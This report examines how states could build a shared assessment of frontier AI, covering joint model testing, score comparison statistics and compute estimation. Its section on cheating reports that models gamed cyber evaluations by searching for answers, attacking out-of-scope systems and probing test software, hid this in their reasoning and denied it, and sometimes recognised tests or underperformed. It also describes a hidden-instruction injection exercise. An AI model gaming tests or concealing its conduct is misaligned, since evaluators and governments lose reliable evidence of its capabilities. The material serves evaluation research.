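# Shared assessment of frontier AI capabilities as an aim of international coordination

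## What a shared assessment is and why states might want one

A shared assessment of frontier AI is a description that several states accept as a basis for their decisions, even where they disagree about policy. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. A full description covers what these models can do, how much computing power goes into them, who builds them and how fast they improve. Governments have pursued a shared assessment as an aim in its own right since 2023, reasoning that countries will struggle to agree on how to respond to the technology if they cannot agree on its capabilities.

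On 7 April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic gave access only to a dozen US technology companies and about 40 other organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Suppose the British and German governments had then had to decide together whether the model warranted joint action, such as an emergency programme to repair hospital and power-grid software.

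The British government had its own test results. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, published them the following week as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system.

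The German government had much less information. Like everyone else, its officials could read the system card, in which Anthropic (2026) reported its own test results. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, an article in The Decoder, relayed what officials from eight European cybersecurity agencies had told Politico. Only the German agency confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model directly. On 28 April, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission still had no access to Project Glasswing, as ActuIA reported in *Claude Mythos* (2026).

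The two governments might reasonably have disagreed about how to respond, but they would probably have disagreed first about what the model could do. Sceptics were arguing in public that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that later compiled the public evidence, noted one of their better arguments, which was that a rival model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. An official who couldn't test the model had little way to weigh that argument against Anthropic's account.

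The British position was not secure either. In June the US government barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of pre-release tests for the first time, when it tested a later version, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. To gather its own evidence about a foreign model, a government depends on the goodwill of the developer and the developer's home state.

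### What the term leaves out

The British institute carried out a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. A shared assessment draws on many such tests and on a good deal of information that tests can't provide. The states involved must also accept it. If Germany had read the British results and doubted the method, they would have remained one country's evidence, however good they were.

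Verification means checking that what a state or company has declared is true. An inspector could confirm that a developer used the number of chips it reported without learning whether the resulting model can attack a network. The distinction between verification and assessment has support in both China and the West. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose co-leads come from Chinese and British institutions, treats making safety evaluations comparable and open to review as one task for international coordination, and making it possible to check safety commitments and track them over time as another.

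Regulation means deciding what to do with an assessment's findings. The closest thing to a shared assessment today is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By design, neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members to the panel for the second edition, Bengio (2026), though the United States declined to back that edition.

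A shared assessment is therefore a fairly undemanding form of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes "coordination", in which parties acknowledge shared viewpoints or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from "collaboration", in which they pursue common goals jointly. States can have a shared assessment with coordination alone, though producing the evidence for it may take some collaboration.

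### How a frontier model comes into the world

Understanding the four kinds of information requires knowing how developers build and distribute these systems. A frontier model is a very large neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer passes huge quantities of text, code and images through the network on thousands of specialised chips, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network predicts the data better. A further stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour. Recent improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The computing power all this takes is called compute. Analysts count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums and multiplications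 that the chips perform.

After training, a model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. What it can do depends partly on how much compute they are prepared to pay for when running it. The model produces its output in tokens, which are roughly fragments of words, and a larger allowance of tokens lets it reason for longer and recover from mistakes. In the British network simulation, the performance of Mythos kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the AI Security Institute expected further gains beyond it.

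Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot withdraw them later. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes the difficulty this creates for European law: the rules already apply to foreign providers, but a downloadable file can still cross the border. A developer may also open a model to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or use it only inside the company, which can go on for months without other governments knowing that the model exists.

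### Four kinds of information

Governments can use information about a model's capabilities to judge how it could help or harm the country if someone used it today. They can't determine this from the size of the training run or the developer's reputation. But capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, and by then its developer may already be using it.

Compute figures can be available earlier. A large training run needs many chips in one place or in a few linked places, so states can use these figures to judge who has the means to build the next frontier model and whether anyone is building it now. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues for disclosure at this stage, on the ground that it can build shared awareness and preparedness before a run starts. Compute is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be, since two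 developers with the same chips can produce models of quite different ability.

Information about developers covers who holds a model's weights, how well they guard them, what they run internally and whom they allow to test their models. In the Mythos case this was arguably the most important information, because one company's decisions determined which governments had evidence. It is also hard to get. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes that nobody systematically collects or publishes information about the capabilities and impacts of current systems, and that companies closely guard much of the crucial data for competitive reasons.

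The rate of progress determines how long the other three stay true. Two years before the Mythos tests, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. An accurate assessment from that time would have misled any government still relying on it in April 2026. A measured trend also helps governments estimate how soon other developers will have the same ability, which a single test cannot show. That estimate matters a great deal to a minister deciding whether to spend the next six months negotiating with one company or repairing software.

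### What the picture is for

States want this information mainly to make AI systems more reliable and to limit proliferation. A reliable system does what its developers and users intend, keeps its safeguards and stays within its authorised task. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states, companies, groups or individuals. Mythos raised both concerns. A government could worry that the model would exceed its instructions while working inside a real network, and that a criminal group would have similar capabilities within a year. Better training and testing help with the first worry, while securing model weights and strengthening defences help with the second.

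Bucknall and colleagues draw on the history of strategic technology for several reasons to pursue either goal with a rival, and two of them apply directly to a shared assessment. Some risks cross borders, so no state can manage them alone. States also sometimes cooperate to reduce uncertainty and the danger of unintended escalation, as with the Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with standardised sensors. China's reaction to Mythos suggests that the second reason applies to AI. Chinese officials, who had no access to the model, saw it as a potential offensive cyber weapon, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web relayed in *China champions open AI to the world*. A state that has to guess at a rival's capability has a strong incentive to guess high, though Chinese officials might have feared Mythos just as much if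 they had seen the test results.

A more self-interested argument comes from former US officials, who hold that talks with China on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The prospect of giving the US that insight can also deter China from such talks.

### Where the aim came from

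In the summer of 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a dedicated body, the Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Experts disagreed widely about the opportunities and dangers of advanced AI, and there was no widely accepted account of where its development was heading. Some of the dangers might need international action before they materialised, which is hard to organise without such an account. The commission would build expert consensus, while a different organisation would set standards and monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues judged the aim worthwhile in most circumstances. But because research on the risks was thin and politics might intrude, they thought a commission with broad political representation might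 fail to build consensus effectively.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. The first item on their agenda in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was identifying risks of shared concern and "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks". They also committed to sustaining that understanding as capabilities grew. They were concerned about deliberate misuse and failures of control, which correspond closely to proliferation and reliability. According to the chair's statement published by the UK government, the countries also welcomed a plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. That plan became the International AI Safety Report.

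At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to more specific wording in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It commits them to steps toward "common international scientific understanding" on aspects of AI safety, which may include sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". This text came closest to an actual exchange of evidence, but it had far fewer parties than the general declaration six months earlier, and China, whose developers most nearly rivalled the American ones, was not among them. Later efforts to close that gap include a United Nations scientific panel and the formal dialogue between the United States and China that was the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

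### The same facts and different policies

The main doubt about shared assessment is that two states can accept every sentence of an assessment and still want opposite things. The signatories at Bletchley recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. In climate policy, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line but have long disagreed about who should cut emissions and by how much.

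Pouget and colleagues concede that shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation, but argue that it was a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks. This seems right. These precedents support the view that agreement on the facts is worth having, but they are weaker evidence that states can reach it on frontier AI. Assessors in those fields could draw largely on published research or government data, whereas a few companies hold the most current evidence about frontier AI. Some critics also argue that disclosure between rivals can make a race worse.

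Even a modest agreed text could have been useful in April 2026. It might have stated that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access, that nobody had yet established whether it could defeat well-defended ones, and that other developers were close behind. The British and German governments could still have argued about whether to press Anthropic for access, but both would have known which systems to repair first and could have repaired them without waiting for each other. An agreed statement of what remained unknown might also have made Chinese officials less likely to assume the worst, provided that Chinese experts had helped write it.

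An agreed description also gives later negotiations a common reference point. For instance, a commitment to protect the weights of models above a certain level of cyber capability requires the parties to mean the same thing by that level. If a government accepts a finding but refuses to act on it, the others at least know that the dispute is about interests or values, and can offer terms. If it rejects the finding, they first have to work out whether it doubts the evidence or dislikes the policy the evidence seems to support.

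## Testing models so that results agree across countries

A commitment to protect the weights of models above a certain level of cyber capability will work only if the parties' institutes, testing the same model, agree on whether it is above that level. In the autumn of 2024 the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tried a much easier comparison, each giving the same primary-school maths problems to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9% and the American institute at 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

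The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The network behind this pilot, which China has not joined, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has since run two larger exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which members gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages to see whether their safeguards held. The other exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Its main aim was to improve testing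 methods, not to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other cyberattacks.

The small pilot is still the clearest comparison of testers, because the later exercises divided the work among them. In the language exercise, Singapore ran nearly all the tests and the other members judged the answers. In the cyber strand, British, Australian and EU testers first aligned their set-ups and then divided the variations among themselves. But the later exercises do provide a lot of evidence about which choices affect a score.

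### From a worry to a score

In a capability evaluation, the evaluator turns a threat into something a model can attempt. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes several ways to do this in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), and a model could pass one of these tests and fail another. An institute worried about biological weapons can compare a new model's biology scores with those of a model it already considers safe. It can test for one skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. More ambitiously, it can have novices work through a simulation of the whole process, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps.

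Tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, show how much the choice of test matters. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model jointly. One test gave K3 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. But in one of ten attempts, K3 completed the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos had been the first to finish. An institute that ran only the browser test would have called K3 a weak attacker, while one that ran only the network test would have concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it initial access.

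The evaluator then needs test items. Most institutes use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful over time, because the answers may have appeared in a model's training data or the tasks may have become so easy that every good model scores near the top. Some tasks are also broken. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber task whose instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py". That error caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so a stronger model might not have been affected. An institute that drops such tasks will report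 a higher score than one that counts them as failures.

Translation causes further problems. For the language exercise, Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test for misuse no longer did so. In the agents exercise, the institutes had to translate software tools as well as instructions, and a tool could fail if they translated a name in the task but not in the tool.

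Results can also differ because institutes have different access to a model. Two institutes may unknowingly test different versions, since companies that host the same open weights can compress them to save memory or limit how much text the model can take in. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can materially change a model's capabilities. Safeguards can affect results even more. In the K3 tests, CAISI and its British partner ran the American comparison models with system-level safeguards disabled to measure their maximum ability. An institute with only public access would have met refusals from the same models and might have scored those refusals as inability.

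Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. The 2024 pilot showed how much it can affect scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the text. The British institute gave Llama basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and they got 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake, but the British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to what the model can do. The American approach seems better for judging danger, because a serious attacker will refine prompts too.

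Computing time is harder to standardise. In the agents exercise, doubling the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, and gains had levelled off before one million. Mythos, tested nine months later, was still improving at 100 million. An institute that applied the earlier limit to the newer model would have badly underrated it. Using the same temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, can also favour one model over another. Seah and colleagues found that raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on a cyber benchmark by about 39% but changed the other model's much less. They suggest that the second model's default settings already limited how varied its output could be.

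The evaluator also has to score the answers. A maths answer is easy to check once the program has found it, but people take a long time to read thousands of free-text answers, so institutes often use another language model to grade them. In the language exercise, the grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. The most common cause was that the grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information, while the humans did not. Disagreement was higher for agents, ranging from 15% to 36% across languages for the better of two graders. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both graders classed the request as harmless.

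Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The annotators sometimes disagreed on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, or whether unblocking a website is unsafe. In doubtful cases, some gave a verdict anyway, while others marked the task as impossible to assess. So two institutes could report different pass rates from the same transcripts, even if both used careful native speakers.

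Scores also depend on a less visible choice about how to count repeated attempts. Each model in the cyber strand tried every task ten times. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 45, solving them in some attempts and failing in others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. If a model solves a task three times out of ten, an institute that averages over attempts will give it 0.3, while one that asks whether the model can do the task at all will give it 1. The average suits a company deciding whether to rely on the model, but the second score is more useful to a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

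### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose one institute gives a model 100 tasks and records 62 successes, and another gives the same model 100 different tasks of the same kind and records 54. Newspapers in the two countries might well report that the institutes disagree.

Each score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For independent samples, the standard error of the gap, which is its typical size from chance alone, is

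√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.070,

or 7.0 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 13.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the second institute's set-up being about 6 points more favourable to the first's being about 22 points more favourable. If the set-ups were in fact equivalent, chance would still produce a gap of at least 8 points about a quarter of the time.

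With n tasks at each institute, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.484 / n). Each institute would therefore need about 290 tasks before an observed gap of 8 points stood out from sampling error. Even then, the institutes would detect a true gap of 8 points only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, they would need nearly 600 tasks each.

If both institutes use the same 100 tasks, they can compare results task by task. Only the tasks on which they disagree can reveal a difference between the set-ups. Suppose they disagree on 12 tasks, with the first institute recording a success on 10 of those and the second on 2. If the set-ups were equivalent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, as often as a coin lands the same way at least ten times in twelve throws. If they instead disagree on 40 tasks, split 24 to 16, the totals are still 62 and 54, but chance could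 easily explain the gap. Publishing results for each task can therefore be as useful as tripling the number of tasks. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, argues in its guidance on statistics that evaluators should adopt an explicit model for analysing their results. The example shows why, since the same two totals may or may not be evidence of a real difference, depending on how many tasks the institutes disagree on.

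Some gaps between teams' results are far too large to be due to chance. The British and American teams' scores on the reading test differed by 9.4 points, which is nearly 19 times the standard error of the difference if the margins they reported are standard errors. Adding more questions would only have measured the gap more precisely. The teams needed to compare their prompts, and they did.

Good elicitation can also make the sampling problem worse, because it can leave fewer tasks for the final score. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators tune prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results only from another part that they have not looked at. Otherwise they risk choosing prompts and settings that suit only the tasks being scored. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score, though it notes that a large benchmark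 needs a smaller share for tuning. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, this leaves 20 to 30 for the final score, and the margin on a score of 62% grows to between 17 and 21 points. Repeating each task helps only up to a point. In the cyber strand, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off.

The most realistic tests have the smallest samples. Ten attempts on the simulated network are enough to distinguish K3's one success from the seven achieved by the best model in earlier tests, but too few to distinguish it from Mythos's three in April. A difference of two successes is too small for a minister to conclude that K3 is a third as good as Mythos at attacking networks.

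### Cheating and other reasons to doubt a score

The two institutes could also get 62 and 54 from the same run. Suppose the model solved 54 tasks as intended and got another eight right by finding the answers online. An institute that checks only the final answer will report 62%, and one that disqualifies cheating will report 54%. Adding more tasks would not make the results agree.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had tested for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. The institute defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. A hacking test has to permit hacking, so the rules specify which systems a model may attack. Without being prompted to, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed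 the test software for the answer.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for its GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for its GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for its Mythos Preview. The differences among the OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model substantially influences how often it cheats. The rates are lower bounds because an automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some.

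When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI therefore has staff read the transcripts behind its published results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. When CAISI searched its own old transcripts with an automated tool, it found several cases of successful cheating on coding and cyber benchmarks.

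There is little time to review transcripts carefully when a government wants an answer within days of a release. Two institutes running the same tests may get different scores if one has fewer staff to read transcripts, and the less thorough institute will tend to report the more alarming result.

Other problems push scores down. Models may recognise tests or underperform in them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported test recognition in Chinese models as well as American ones. Because of such problems, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Once reviewers have ruled out cheating, a success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. A failure may mean that it can't, or that the evaluator used poor prompts, too small a token budget or a broken environment.

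People can agree on a score and still draw opposite conclusions from it. In one part of the agents exercise, the user gave the agent a harmless task, but an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in the material it would read. Both models resisted these attacks better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the results thought this was because the models were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and pointed to the larger number of failed tool calls. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. An institute that published only the pass rates could have led Farsi-speaking users to believe that the models' safeguards were stronger in their language.

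### What the network has agreed

NAAIMES completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators and draws on existing guidance, mainly a NIST document on automated benchmarks. Many of its recommendations directly address problems that arose in the joint exercises.

Evaluators should write down what they want to measure, and why, before they choose a benchmark, and they should read some of its items themselves. They should start with small trial runs and compare the results with published scores, because a large discrepancy may mean that the model is running in a degraded state. They should run several trials per item and report the uncertainty. If a language model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its verdicts. Evaluators should also keep complete logs, including the model version,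 the company that hosted it, every setting and whether safeguards were on, so that someone else can repeat the test.

The most useful recommendation for international comparison is to treat scoring and elicitation separately. NAAIMES holds that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, marking guides and graders for every model. Evaluators may vary how they prompt each model if the aim is to find out what it can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Under this approach, the Americans could have kept their better prompt in the 2024 reading test. The institutes would have had to agree in advance whether they were measuring ordinary use or full ability, and to record how much effort each had put into elicitation.

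The agreement, however, covers only automated tests drawn from existing benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps human users, and assessments that depend on specialist experts. The simulated network attack, which provided some of the most important evidence about both Mythos and K3, is a test of an agent and so falls outside the agreement. The document also does not cover how to interpret results, which is where governments are most likely to disagree. The members have so far agreed on methods only for the easier tests, which seems a sensible place to start.

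The members have also not settled which precautions an institute should keep when it cannot afford them all, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test but not said so. At a meeting in late 2025, members and companies could not agree on how flexible the templates for reporting results should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

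Members have begun to publish answers to some of these questions. The French institute proposes that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show something. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons or techniques for defeating safeguards. Both pieces appear in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which names the capabilities of agents as a priority for further work. Canada's exception makes a shared assessment harder, because the results most important for security will be the hardest for other states to check.

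### Testing a rival's models

The members of the network can at least share code and argue over transcripts. The United States and China mostly test each other's models by their own methods and choose which results to publish. The published American tests are more detailed. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also treated censorship in the models as a possible risk to American national security. A Chinese official would have had little reason to accept this account as neutral, even if every measurement in it was correct.

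In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, but trailed the American frontier by about eight months. According to Digital Today, the estimate rests on nine benchmarks in five areas and puts V4 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. V4 scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. If those points work as they do in CAISI's later cyber index, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, V4 had about three times the odds of Kimi K2.5.

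The K3 assessment followed in July, within a week of the model's release and before Moonshot had published the weights. K3 scored 32% on the browser test. The best open-weight model of the previous month, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had scored 24%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the top American models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%. Those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. On the simulated network, they reached step 28.5 of 32 on average and K3 reached step 17. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

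This assessment is one-sided, but much of it is good evidence. CAISI called the results preliminary and explained that K3's overall cyber score had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark. Britain took part, so a second government vouched for the numbers. The browser benchmark is public, and K3's weights were due for release within days, so Chinese researchers could in principle rerun that test on K3. Reproducing the comparison with the top American models would have been harder, because those models were unnamed and ran without their usual safeguards.

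The nearest Chinese counterpart comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In July 2025 they published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory issued a technical report that applied it to Chinese and American models. The report covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication. For each area, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risk it treats as intolerable. Under the framework, development or deployment should stop if a model crosses the red line.

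None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and said firmer claims would need more detailed study. These findings are now far out of date, particularly on cyberattacks. But they show that Chinese researchers were testing for many of the same dangers as Western institutes and were willing to place Chinese models in the yellow zone alongside American ones. Concordia AI later added a public platform that monitors such risks across models from several countries.

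The two bodies of work are hard to combine. CAISI mainly reports how far a Chinese model is from the best American ones. The Shanghai laboratory reports which zone a model falls into, and the zones include a judgement about what developers should do. A model eight months behind the frontier can still be in the yellow zone, and a model at the frontier can be in the green one. To compare their findings, the two sides would need to publish raw results on common tasks before converting them into a ranking or a colour.

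American and Chinese testers could begin with an open-weight model, as the network did with Llama. They could download the same weights for DeepSeek V4 or K3, run a public benchmark and exchange their logs, without either side disclosing anything about an unreleased model. Cyber tests would probably be too sensitive to start with, since the logs could reveal attack techniques. A mathematics or general programming benchmark would be less risky, and the pilot showed that even a school arithmetic test can expose faults in how institutes measure. However, this approach would leave out the models that worry Chinese officials most, because the most capable American models have closed weights.

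## Counting the computing power behind frontier models

A government that cannot test a closed model can still estimate how much compute its developer has, because the chips come from very few firms. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the American company Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

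The chips also need large buildings and a lot of electricity. The most powerful AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, which is enough for a city the size of San Diego. Better algorithms or cleaner training data can matter just as much to a model, but outsiders have no comparable way to see them.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

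The first method counts the arithmetic that a model's design requires. In a standard "dense" network, each token of training text passes through every parameter, or weight. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

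A developer that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out both methods, prefers this one whenever the developer has published enough about the model. But many models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. If 40 billion of the 400 billion were active, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, so an analyst who knew the model's size but not its design could be wrong by a factor of ten.

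Analysts use the second method when they know more about the hardware than about the model:

training compute ≈ chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run uses

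100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that appears in several laws, after about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, it would total 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and pass that mark after 39 days. At 50%, it would total 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and pass the mark after 23 days.

Not knowing the utilisation adds fairly little error to the estimate. An analyst can make bigger mistakes about the number of chips, the length of the run or the chips' speed. Most AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the speed Nvidia normally advertises is double what applies to most uses. An analyst who gets both wrong will be out by a factor of four.

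Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much the analysts had to assume. It is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of its estimate for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the lowest. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 has the lowest grade because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, too wide to show whether the model exceeded any of the main legal thresholds.

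When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using other models whose compute is known. This is reasonable as a last resort, but using such estimates as evidence that compute predicts capability would be circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

States could take a common method from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers, which include both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach. States would still need the inputs for either one, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

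### Data centres seen from above

Outsiders can observe AI data centres even though they can rarely observe the training runs inside them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then look for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

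The cooling equipment is the most informative, because it has to remove nearly all the heat that the chips produce. The analysts use the type, number and size of the units to estimate how much power the computing hardware can draw. They then work out which chips the owner probably installed and how many that power would support. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

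At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The method works badly for Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

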